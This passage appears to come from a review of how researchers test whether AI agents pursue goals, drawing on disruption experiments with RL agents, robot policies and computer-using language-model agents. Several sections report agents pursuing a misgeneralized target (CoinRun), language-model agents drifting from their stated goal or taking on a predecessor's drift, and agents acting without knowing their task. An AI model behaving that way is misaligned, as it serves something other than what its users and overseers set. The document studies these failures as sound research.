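The control was the same agent with its internal memory reset at the moment of the swap, as if a new episode were beginning. It scored almost exactly the same as the agent that kept its memory, so pursuing the first goal left nothing in the agent's memory that interfered with the second.

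The comparison doesn't by itself show that the agent pursues either goal. An agent with no memory would pass because it has nothing to reset, and so would one that moved at random. Stooke and colleagues therefore also plotted the score of random actions. If the agent scores well above that on the second goal, it can't be replaying a route to the first, and the goal input must be affecting where it goes. This is like turning a thermostat's dial and seeing the temperature change to match. It identifies the agent's target, but that target is set from outside, and the agent needs no tendency of its own to keep one goal rather than another.

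One case in the same study comes closer to James's test of finding another way round. The researchers put a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world without a ramp, a setup that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it to the pyramid. The researchers acknowledge that the throwing may have been a general habit for situations in which the agent doesn't know what to do. The agent failed on tasks that needed several ramps.

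Robots that learn by imitation are much worse at changing goals. *DeRail* (2026) changed the written instruction while the arm was moving, discarded any queued actions and cleared the policy's stored context. The table gives the percentage of runs in one set of simulated tasks that completed the new task.

| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
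| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| FastWAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

On a second set of tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 23.3 per cent for switches between steps 9 and 15 to 0.8 per cent for switches between steps 21 and 27. This is far worse than the 9.4-point loss in CALVIN-MAX when the instruction changed. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different policies, so the usual size of the effect is unclear.

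The researchers had cleared the memory, so the old instruction could affect the robot only through the physical situation it had produced. For example, a gripper that had been moving towards a bowl was now next to it, and in the demonstrations a gripper next to a bowl nearly always grasped it. Some robots completed a task that was not part of the current instruction, and others moved partway towards completing one. Even policies fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often kept reaching for a nearby object when given that instruction midway through an episode.

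The new instruction still had some influence, though. *DeRail* describes a correction that compares the policy's action under the new instruction with its action under a competing one and exaggerates the difference:

corrected action = new + w(new − competing)

Suppose the correct movement is to the left, but the competing instruction produces a rightward movement of 1.0 and the new instruction a rightward movement of 0.8. With w at 5, the corrected action is 0.8 + 5 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.2, a leftward movement. On the second set of tasks, this correction raised π0.5's score from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent for switches between steps 15 and 21.

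*Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) counts both completing the old task and running out of time as failures. That is reasonable for measuring whether the robot obeys, but an experimenter who wants to know its target should record the two outcomes separately.

Language-model agents can also recognise a new goal without following it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had instructions first to minimise emissions and then, past a stated threshold, to maximise profit. The newer models consistently identified the new goal, but most of those tested didn't stick to it. In a 32-step version, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently stopped drifting within ten steps of the change. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) attributes such drift mainly to agents continuing the pattern of their earlier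 behaviour, because agents drifted less when meaningless text replaced the first phase.

### A cue stored in the agent's position

A push can also change where an agent is going. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) tested this in a T-shaped maze, where a wide corridor leads to a junction with a reward at the end of one arm. A tile at the start of the corridor shows which arm to take, grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight long before the agent reaches the junction.

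One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both almost always chose the correct arm. The agent without memory in effect stored the cue in its own position. It walked to the left side of the corridor after grass and the right side after sand, and the side it was on determined which way it turned at the junction.

The agent with memory took the same direct paths in undisturbed runs, so those runs couldn't show this. The researchers therefore pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The table gives the estimated probability, in per cent, of reaching the correct arm.

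| Agent | Grass, no push | Sand, no push | Grass, pushed | Sand, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Without memory | 99.0 | 97.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 |

After the push, the agent without memory went to the wrong arm 89 per cent of the time after grass and 99.6 per cent of the time after sand. It still walked competently to the end of an arm, and every action depended on what it currently saw, so it was not replaying a fixed sequence of actions. The push had replaced its only record of which arm to choose with a record of the opposite arm.

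The other agent's recovery shows that it remembered either the cue or the turn the cue implied. It doesn't show that the agent was heading for the reward, because the cue always indicated the arm with the reward. If someone moved the reward to the other arm while the agent was in the corridor, the agent would probably still go where the cue had indicated.

In another maze, Déletang and colleagues broke the usual link between the reward's location and the floor type by changing the layout before the agent set off. One agent had trained in mazes where the floor type always matched the reward's location. When they set the reward's location independently of the floor, this agent reached the reward only about half the time, which is chance. When they set the floor independently of the reward, it went where the floor indicated about 99 per cent of the time. A second agent, trained with every combination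 of floor and location, reached the reward 99.6 per cent of the time.

### Replacing a robot's memory

If an agent stores its target in memory, an experimenter can change the target without changing the agent's environment. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) studies a simulated robot that picks up a block and later has to return it to the tray it came from. Both trays are empty by then, so the current camera image can't show which one is correct, and the robot's policy has to rely on its stored history.

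Partway through the task, the researchers replaced that history with one from an episode in which the block had come from the other tray. They left the current images and the robot's physical state unchanged. As a control, they repeated the procedure but inserted the robot's own history. The table gives the number of successes for two policies.

| Policy | Own history restored | Opposite history |
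|---|---|---|
| BridgeVLA++ | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Mem-0 | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the opposite history, both policies headed for the wrong tray in all 48 runs. Judging by the success rate alone, the robots would seem to have stopped working, but they were still acting on the target in the substituted memory. The 48 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 24 pairs of episodes for BridgeVLA++ and 12 for Mem-0.

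The replacement redirected the robot rather than just confusing the policy. In a separate experiment with Mem-0, the robot set off towards the tray in the substituted history more often after a replacement than after the memory was cleared. The difference was 58 percentage points at an early stage of the task and 67 points at a late one.

Memory was a less reliable guide in their other tests. They gave Mem-0 two different histories that led to the same present, and its actions differed in all 64 pairs. But it chose the correct tray only 72.9 per cent of the time, and it was right in every repeat for just 20 pairs. In another task, changing the history changed every action slightly but never changed which tray the robot chose. A difference in actions between matched runs is therefore enough to show that an agent responds, but it can have nothing to do with the agent's target.

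The effect was also much weaker on a real two-armed robot with retrained versions of Mem-0. Swapping the histories turned the arm towards the new history's tray in only 3 of 16 comparisons, and in 9 it didn't change the arm's direction.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong target

In the T-maze and the memory experiment, someone interfered with the agent's record of where to go. Training alone can also produce an agent that heads skilfully for the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

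Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the hazards on the way. With so many different levels, the agents could not have done this by memorising a sequence of moves.

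"The end of the level" is an ambiguous target, since an agent that always moves right and an agent that looks for the wall both end up there. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got that far. Yet the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so an experimenter who inferred the target from those estimates would have wrongly chosen the wall.

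Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents miss it much less often. Training on varied levels had taught them to handle obstacles, but they could learn that the coin mattered only if its position varied too.

Langosco and colleagues made all these changes before play began and did not test a disruption during an episode. One possible test would be to wait until the agent is halfway through a level and then move the coin to a spot just behind it. An agent that follows the coin should turn round, while one that moves right should carry on. Pushing the agent back to the left would reveal little, because it would run right again whichever target it had.

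An agent that carried on might be unable to turn back because it never needed to go left in training. Agents trained with randomly placed coins could serve as a control to show that turning back is learnable. As another check, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the goal they are suspected of pursuing, and on levels where the suspected and intended goals agree. If an agent does well on both but badly on the intended goal when the two goals differ, the wrong target is a better explanation than a lack of skill.

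Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction between a wrong goal and a memorised route mathematical. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the path an agent takes:

p_agent(path) = Σ P(goal) × P(path | goal)

p_device(path) = Σ P(rule) × P(path | rule)

The first total is a sum over possible goals, and the second is a sum over simple rules that link what is directly ahead to an action. If the first total is larger, the path looks goal-directed, and the goals that contribute most to it are the most likely targets. This is the same reasoning as the 81-to-1 calculation, with many more candidates.

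They applied it to artificial paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent of being goal-directed to a path imitating an agent that heads straight for the goal's old location from any starting point. It gave 6.7 per cent to a path that wandered at random until it crossed the usual route and then followed that route to the end. The researchers didn't include a route tracker, which would steer back to the route instead of wandering and might well be classed as goal-directed. They also warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

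### Moving the agent, the object and the landmark separately

A fuller test would move each candidate target without moving the others. On the number line with an object and a flag at 10, the experimenter can wait until the agent reaches 5, then push it to 7, move the flag to 3, move the object to 14, or do any combination of these. The table shows where each of four simple agents would stop.

| What moves | Replays ten moves | Goes to remembered place | Follows flag | Follows object |
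|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Flag | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Object | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Agent and flag | 12 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Agent and object | 12 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Flag and object | 10 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| All three | 12 | 10 | 3 | 14 |

The experimenter should record where the agent stops, not just whether it reaches the object. If the task is to reach the object, only the last agent succeeds whenever the object moves, but the other three stop in different places, and those places show what guided them. The experimenter should also allow at least fourteen steps, because the walk from 5 to 14 takes nine.

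The last row by itself separates all four agents, but the other rows are still necessary. A real policy may use several guides at once, as π0.5 did, and follow the object only while the flag is beside it. Moving everything together could also make the scene so unfamiliar that the agent fails for that reason alone. The experimenter should make the same moves before the episode starts too, as in CALVIN-MAX's early-change runs.

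If the experimenter pushes the agent without moving anything else and its destination shifts by exactly the length of the push, the agent is probably replaying a fixed sequence of actions. If it instead goes to another place where episodes sometimes end, as in the T-maze, it may be using its own position as a memory. Testing for this requires a task with at least two possible destinations and a cue that disappears. The experimenter could then replace the agent's stored history as a fourth change.

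An object's features may also need to be tested separately. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it was mostly following the colour. Only moving the yellow line around would have suggested that it was following the line.

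## Computer-using agents driven away from their task

Computer-using agents are language models that receive screenshots and respond with mouse and keyboard actions. Their target is a written request that stays in their input until the task ends, so it is harder to erase than in the T-maze, where a push could erase the agent's only record of which arm to choose. An experimenter can disrupt such an agent by forcing a few wrong actions, such as opening an unrelated program.

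A computer-using agent can still read its request after a disruption, as can a vision-language-action model, whereas a walking robot's target exists only in its trained network. The computer's state mostly stays the same while the agent decides what to do, and the agent can easily undo many wrong actions by closing a window or pressing a shortcut, although an overwritten file may be lost permanently. The agent also usually receives a record of its earlier screens and actions, where a wrong action may be easy to spot.

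### A copy of the agent as saboteur

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested five agents on OSWorld, a set of Linux desktop tasks, and four of them on a similar set for Windows. They recorded runs in which each agent succeeded, then replayed each run's actions three times without the agent. They kept a run only if all three replays completed the task. About 64 per cent of the candidate cases passed. As in Atari, success in these undisturbed runs is therefore no evidence of feedback.

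Next, they picked a step partway through each run and handed control to a perturbing agent, which was the same model with different instructions. It received the original request and the correct next action, and was told to do something else that made the screen look completely different, preferably through one drastic action rather than several small mistakes. It took one action in the short test and up to five in the long test. GPT-5.4 was given two actions in the short test because it nearly always began by taking a screenshot, which changes nothing.

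Bang and colleagues dropped cases where the screen looked much the same after the disruption. They also required the benchmark's checker to report failure at that point, but a half-finished task would fail the check even without a disruption. A better control, which they don't report, would be to replay the remaining actions straight from the disrupted screen and confirm that they fail.

The tested agent then took over with its ordinary prompt. It saw the screens and actions from the start of the run up to the disruption, and nothing marked the wrong actions as someone else's.

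### Scoring by replay

To decide whether an agent had recovered, the researchers stopped it after a fixed number of steps and replayed the rest of the original run's actions. They call this goal-oriented action replay. The agent passed if the replay completed the task and the screen before the replay was almost identical to the screen before the disruption. The replay can expose differences that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file.

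The test can penalise an agent for finishing the task, because it rewards returning to the old route. On the number line, suppose an experimenter pushes an agent from 5 to 2 when the original run had five moves left. If the agent may take three steps before the replay, it walks back to 5, the replay carries it to 10, and it passes. If it may take eight steps, it reaches 10 by itself, the replay carries it on to 15, and it fails.

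The table shows the percentage of OSWorld cases in which each agent returned to the earlier state after a short disruption, averaged over three sets of cases. The undisturbed figures are ordinary success rates on the benchmark.

| Agent | Cases per set | Undisturbed success | Returned, 2 steps allowed | Returned, 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 | 70.3 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
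| GPT-5.4 | 120 | not given | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 120 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 120 | 54.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The undisturbed figures measure finished tasks across the benchmark, while the other figures measure returns to an earlier screen, using only runs that had originally succeeded. Subtracting one column from another therefore doesn't give the effect of the disruption.

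Claude's rate falls from 27.0 to 6.4 per cent when it has more steps, which would be strange if the test measured its ability to complete the task. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents still recover poorly when given extra steps. The scoring rule seems at least as likely to explain the drop, since an agent that closes the stray window and resumes its work will be well past the earlier screen ten steps later. How often the agents would have finished the task if left alone is unknown.

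The researchers also told agents explicitly to go back and gave them a screenshot of the earlier state, which raised the return rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the two benchmarks. The researchers infer that the agents have an ability to recover that they don't ordinarily use. That is probably right in part, since an agent that can restore a screen on request must be able to find the necessary actions. But the new instructions also told the agents to stop once they had arrived, which removes the penalty for carrying on, so the gain overstates the ordinary agents' failure to recover.

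### What training may have to do with it

Bang and colleagues describe EvoCUA and UI-TARS as post-trained for computer use, meaning they were trained further for it after their general training. Qwen3.5-9B had no such training, and the paper doesn't describe how Claude or GPT-5.4 was trained. EvoCUA and UI-TARS gained least from explicit instructions to go back. The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward towards completion may have weakened the two models' ability to recover.

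This fits what happens to robots that learn from demonstrations without corrections, but the comparison is weak because each agent faced disruptions of its own making in tasks it had solved. Presentation software made up 38 per cent of EvoCUA's cases and 13 per cent of UI-TARS's. The web browser made up a quarter of UI-TARS's cases and none of EvoCUA's. UI-TARS also had the highest rate of unprompted return of all five agents when allowed ten steps, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on specialists.

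In a cleaner comparison, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps of computer use and tested them on tasks in which something had already gone wrong. A copy trained on human demonstrations without corrections finished 10.4 per cent of the tasks. Replacing a tenth of the data with examples of people correcting their own mistakes raised this only to 11.5 per cent, but replacing the same tenth with corrections of agents' mistakes raised it to 19.5 per cent. DAgger's success with racing karts also suggests that training on corrections of agents' mistakes helps.

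### Noticing, undoing and resuming

An agent that ends up in the wrong window may fail to notice, notice but not undo the damage, or undo it and then lose its place. Bang and colleagues have little evidence about whether agents notice. They compared the agents' written reasoning with the text of the recovery instructions and found less similarity when the agents hadn't received those instructions. We would expect this even if the agents had noticed, because people and models tend to echo a prompt they have just read.

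Bu and colleagues scored whether an agent noticed a mistake separately from whether it finished the task. They took failed runs from 12 agents, had people find the mistake that caused each failure, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. A tested agent then took over the run, with its history, at one of several points. It could finish the task by any route, within 50 steps including those it had inherited. They used a second model to judge whether the agent's first thought acknowledged the mistake. The table gives percentages for five of the agents.

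| Agent | Takes over before the mistake | 1 step after it | 5 steps after it | Acknowledges the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The first column is the matched undisturbed condition, in which the agent inherits only correct steps. (The paper defines it that way twice, but its account of how the cases were built implies that the mistake itself was included. If so, the true losses are larger.)

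One step after a mistake, UI-TARS succeeded 86 per cent as often as it did without one. In the other experiment, it returned to the earlier screen in fewer than one case in ten, whether it was allowed two steps or ten. The disruptions there were more drastic, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably arises because the first experiment measured whether it completed the task and the second measured whether it returned to the earlier screen.

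Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. GUI-Owl fits this view poorly, because it completed the task after a mistake more often than it acknowledged the mistake. It may have noticed some mistakes only after its first thought, or some may have needed no correction. Across agents, success averaged 42.6 per cent when the mistake was an action that had no effect, and 12.7 per cent when an earlier agent had been working on the wrong file or cells. An agent could also reach the target without registering that anything went wrong, by choosing a sensible next action from the current screen, as the policy that steps towards 10 does after a push.

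Noticing a mistake doesn't guarantee recovering from it. GPT-5.1 acknowledged mistakes about as often alone as when paired with Jedi-7B, a model that turns its plans into precise clicks, but the pair finished far more tasks. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to better recovery once a mistake is noticed. But the first column suggests that the pair may simply be better at the tasks, since it was more than twice as successful even when there was no mistake to recover from.

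An agent may find a disruption harder to notice when its history doesn't record it. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added stray clicks and minimised windows to OSWorld tasks. They observed that agents often attributed these changes to their own previous action, or pursued whatever had just opened. One agent was creating a file when a stray click opened a menu, and it explored the menu instead of continuing. Still, the average drop in task completion was modest. UI-TARS-1.5-7B finished 24.2 per cent of tasks undisturbed, 22.5 per cent with a stray click and 20.8 per cent with a minimised window.

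The failures that Bang and colleagues describe in most detail happen when an agent resumes from a state that is only nearly right. In one, the cursor was resting on the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the document, but the agent scrolled as though the font menu were still open. They also tried adding automatic error detection and recovery to whole tasks. Claude's score rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent and EvoCUA's fell from 54.9 to 51.6, but with two runs each, these changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

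### A goal that the agent can reread

If an agent notices the stray window, closes it and finishes the slide, it may have pursued the goal through the disruption. But the agent receives the request again at every step, so it could also have just done what anyone reading that request in front of that screen would do. On this second account, the goal persisted in the text of the request, which the disruption didn't change, rather than in the agent.

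One can argue that an agent whose target is stored in its prompt is still pursuing a goal, because it shouldn't matter where the target is stored. Someone who keeps checking a shopping list is still trying to buy what is on it. Nagel judges goal pursuit only by how a system behaves, so on his account the agent and its prompt together qualify as well as any other system does.

A model can also reread its goal and still fail to return to it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, the instruction to maximise a fund's profits stayed in the prompt throughout. The newer models followed it for 30 steps when they worked alone. When they took over from a weaker model that had drifted towards low-emission stocks, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. All of them had the same instruction, so the models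 that returned to it must have given it more weight relative to their history than the others did.

An agent that returns to its task may also be using neither the request nor any goal of its own. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through simulated household and shopping tasks, but left the history and current observation unchanged. The agents were allowed to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3 per cent of responses in one household environment and 94.6 per cent in the shopping one. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when recent events suggested a concrete next step, and 28.9 per cent when they left a choice open. Similarly, if an agent closes a stray window after a disruption and sees a half-completed form again, the form alone may be enough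 to prompt its next action.

A control experiment would separate these explanations by changing the request after the disruption, just before the agent regains control, while leaving the screen and the history unchanged.

| Request after the disruption | Agent that rereads the request | Agent that carries the goal in its history | Agent that follows cues on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still task A | returns to A | returns to A | does what the screen suggests |
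| Blank | stops or asks | returns to A | does what the screen suggests |
| Task B | does B | returns to A | does what the screen suggests |

Bang and colleagues ran only the first row, where the first two agents behave the same way. The third agent will behave that way too if the screen suggests task A, so the disruption should leave the agent on a screen that suggests something else. The experimenter should make the same changes in undisturbed runs, and should test the agent with and without its own earlier notes. Those notes often restate the task, which is why Liu and colleagues removed them.

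Researchers have so far tested the other two rows only without a disruption, and the models differed. *Inherited Goal Drift* reversed the goal in the prompt after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old goal. Liu and colleagues found that further training on recorded runs generally made models more likely to repeat an action that suited the old task but not the new one. Models sometimes did this even after reading the new request correctly. One wrote that its task was to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

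## What recovery rules out, and how to score it

As with the computer-using agents, a recovery usually has several possible explanations. The agent may have replayed a fixed sequence that still worked. Passive stability in its body or surroundings may have undone the disruption. The agent may have steered back to a stored route, or it may have learned a separate reaction to every familiar state, including the one the disruption put it in. Or it may pursue the target by whatever route is open.

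Different controls exclude different explanations. If replaying the agent's actions without feedback fails after the same disruption, neither replay nor passive stability can explain the agent's success. Moving the target makes a stored route useless. Putting the agent in a state it can't have met in training means it has no memorized reaction to use. The table applies these tests to the main experiments.

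| Agent | Disruption | Control | Explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN in Atari games | actions repeat at random | the Brute, which memorises sequences | long, exactly timed replay |
| Oscillator-driven walkers | random pushes | policies with feedback | none; the oscillators ignore the body |
| DQN in Amidar | handover in mid-game | its ordinary games | none; it missed much of the available reward |
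| SAC humanoids | handover from another agent | the first agent carries on | probably replay, though without a replay control |
| Ten robot policies in CALVIN-MAX | block moves during the reach | the same move made early | replay of the old grasp, in most runs |
| π0.5 on a simulated arm | arm joints displaced | replay of an undisturbed run | replay and passive stability |
| π0.5 on a simulated arm | path blocked | replay of an undisturbed run | none; it did little better than the replay |
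| XLand agent | stated goal changes | memory reset, random actions | replaying or tracking the first route |
| T-maze agent with memory | push to the opposite wall | agent without memory | a reaction to its current position alone |
| Computer-using agents | forced wrong actions | replay of the undisturbed run | none; a replay from the disrupted screen is missing |

The strongest evidence from the experiments is against replay. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 usually finished its task after the simulator displaced the arm's joints, while the replay usually failed. The arm's own controllers were running in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Route tracking remains a possible explanation, because a displaced arm only has to return to its usual path.

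Learned reactions are harder to rule out, since experimenters seldom know every state an agent met in training. XLand is an exception, because its designers knew that goals never changed during a training episode. Evidence that an agent will take any open route to its goal is rare. The best examples are the XLand agent that walked up a fallen slab to reach a pyramid, and LingBot-VA, which usually got past obstacles in its path.

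### Five measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the share of disrupted runs that succeed. It can be high because the agent recovers well or because the disruptions were harmless.

Loss against a matched run is the drop in success from undisturbed runs to disrupted ones. It makes weak agents look better than they are because their success rate is already low and can't fall far, as SmolVLA's small drop in LIBERO-MAX showed.

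The recovery rate counts only runs that the disruption would have ruined. These are the pairs in which the undisturbed run succeeds and the replay fails after the disruption:

recovery rate = pairs the agent saves ÷ pairs the disruption would have ruined

Time to return is the number of extra steps the agent needs compared with its matched run. The range is the set of disruptions from which it usually recovers, such as all pushes up to a certain size.

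Suppose an experimenter tests an arm that puts a block in a tray. There are 100 matched pairs, with 25 pushes each of 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm. Every undisturbed success takes 50 steps, and the limit is 100 steps. Tests with a scripted controller have already shown that the task is still possible after every push. The experimenter also replays the arm's undisturbed actions after each push.

| Undisturbed run | Replay after the push | Pairs | Agent succeeds after the push |
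|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 50 | 48 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 30 | 12 |
| Fails | Fails | 20 | 10 |

The agent succeeds in 70 of the 100 disrupted runs, only 10 points below its undisturbed success rate of 80 per cent. But its recovery rate is 40 per cent (12 of the 30 runs in which the push matters). Someone who read only the overall success rates would wrongly think that the agent copes well with pushes.

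The loss is small partly because the push happened to turn some failures into successes, perhaps by freeing an arm that had got stuck. Zhang and colleagues sort matched pairs by whether each run succeeded. In the invented data, 60 pairs succeed in both runs, 10 fail in both, 20 succeed only without the push, and 10 succeed only with it. The push therefore ruined 20 of the 80 undisturbed successes, or a quarter, but subtracting one success rate from the other shows a loss of only 10 points. In CALVIN-MAX, no policy's net loss reached 10 points, but Pakdamansavoji found that between 5.4 and 25.7 per cent of undisturbed successes failed after the change, depending on the policy.

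Leaving out the replay would also distort the result. The agent still succeeded after the disruption in 60 of the 80 cases where it succeeded without one, which looks like 75 per cent recovery, but in 48 of those 60 the planned movements would have worked anyway. The replay control makes the estimate less precise because it leaves only 30 informative pairs, so the 95 per cent interval for the recovery rate runs from about 25 to 58 per cent.

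The overall rate also conceals a sharp limit:

| Push | Undisturbed successes | Replay fails | Agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 cm | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 cm | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 cm | 20 | 16 | 1 |

The agent recovers from 11 of 14 pushes of up to 10 cm, but from only 1 of 16 pushes of 20 cm. Leaving out the 20 cm pushes would have raised the reported recovery rate from 40 to 79 per cent. A recovery rate therefore means little without the sizes of the disruptions, and a table like this one is more useful than an average.

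Suppose the twelve recoveries took 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 30 extra steps. Their median is 6, but this leaves out the 18 runs that never returned. Over all 30 runs there is no median time to return, because fewer than half had returned when time ran out. If the agent had given up on every difficult case, the median of its recoveries would be even lower.

The same list shows how a tight time limit lowers the recovery rate. With a limit of 58 steps instead of 100, three of the twelve recoveries would count as failures, and the rate would fall to 30 per cent. Counting cases where recovery was impossible also lowers the rate. If five of the sixteen 20 cm pushes that ended in failure had put the tray out of reach, a fair rate would leave them out, giving 12 out of 25, or 48 per cent.

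Pakdamansavoji checked for impossible cases by looking through 400 disrupted scenes from one policy, without seeing the outcomes. None was clearly impossible and two were unclear. CALVIN-MAX also includes a null control, which stops a run at the usual moment and then continues it without changing anything. Of 293 such runs, 290 had the same outcome as the original on every instruction. At this rate, about one in 100 pairs would differ by chance even in a carefully built simulator, and probably more on a real robot.

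Bang and colleagues score whether an agent returns to an earlier state rather than whether it reaches the target. Returning can be valuable in itself. When they took tasks that EvoCUA had failed and restarted it from just before its mistake, a few attempts achieved more than the same number of attempts from the beginning.

### Scoring each movement

All of these measures depend on whether or when the agent reaches the goal. Lee and McShea instead score the movements along the way. Their persistence measure, P, compares the share of moves towards the goal with R, the share expected by chance.

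For bacteria, they used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant more concentrated at one end. They noted each bacterium's position every half second, counted a move as good if it went up the gradient, and scored each stretch of the channel separately. In one stretch, 14,510 of 27,803 moves were good, which gives a persistence of 0.044.

They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate, using one finger and moving along the lines of a grid. The person did this 40 times. The plate's edges restrict which moves are possible, so they calculated R separately for each distance. At one to two grid units from the source, chance would make 37.9 per cent of moves good, and 89 of the person's 136 moves were good:

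P = (0.654 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379) = 0.44

At distances of up to 12 units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.48. The person could feel the heat only within about four units on average, but still scored above chance further out. Lee and McShea attribute this partly to the person avoiding the edges and searching new parts of the plate. A sensible search can therefore look like movement towards a goal the searcher hasn't yet detected.

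Nobody disturbed the bacteria or the person, but Lee and McShea argue that the cause of a deviation doesn't matter, because persistence is a tendency to move towards the goal from any point. Their argument is reasonable for an agent that uses only its current position, but not for one with a clock, such as the route tracker.

The measure also penalises detours. With a chance rate of one half, an agent that takes four steps away from its target to get round a wall and then ten towards it scores 0.43, while an agent that walks straight up to the wall and stops there scores 1. Persistence is therefore a good measure of steering in open space, but it is misleading for James's test of finding another way round.

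### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps predict what it does. They represent the goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and compare predictions based on that goal with predictions based on random choice.

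Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse with this goal might still make mistakes, so the model includes a reliability parameter β:

probability of going towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses correctly more often. The score uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

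score = average log probability under the goal model − log probability under random choice

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Scores add up over several decisions, so many slightly biased moves can provide as much evidence as one perfect choice. If each of a bacterium's moves is a separate choice and 52 in 100 go the right way, each move scores about 0.0008, and the bacterium needs roughly 870 moves to match the mouse.

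A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They suggest a signed version to distinguish seeking from avoiding.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal region, the score for reaching it also fell, even for an optimal policy. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because more behaviours lead to success. For the same reason, a push is uninformative if an agent that simply replayed its original actions would still succeed.

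The score's main weakness is that it covers only situations the agent ordinarily encounters. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that turns right whatever it smells gets a perfect score of 0.69 for seeking cheese. If someone starts putting the cheese on either side at random, the mouse's score drops to 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit familiar conditions. An experimenter could do this by calculating the score only from what agents do after a disruption.

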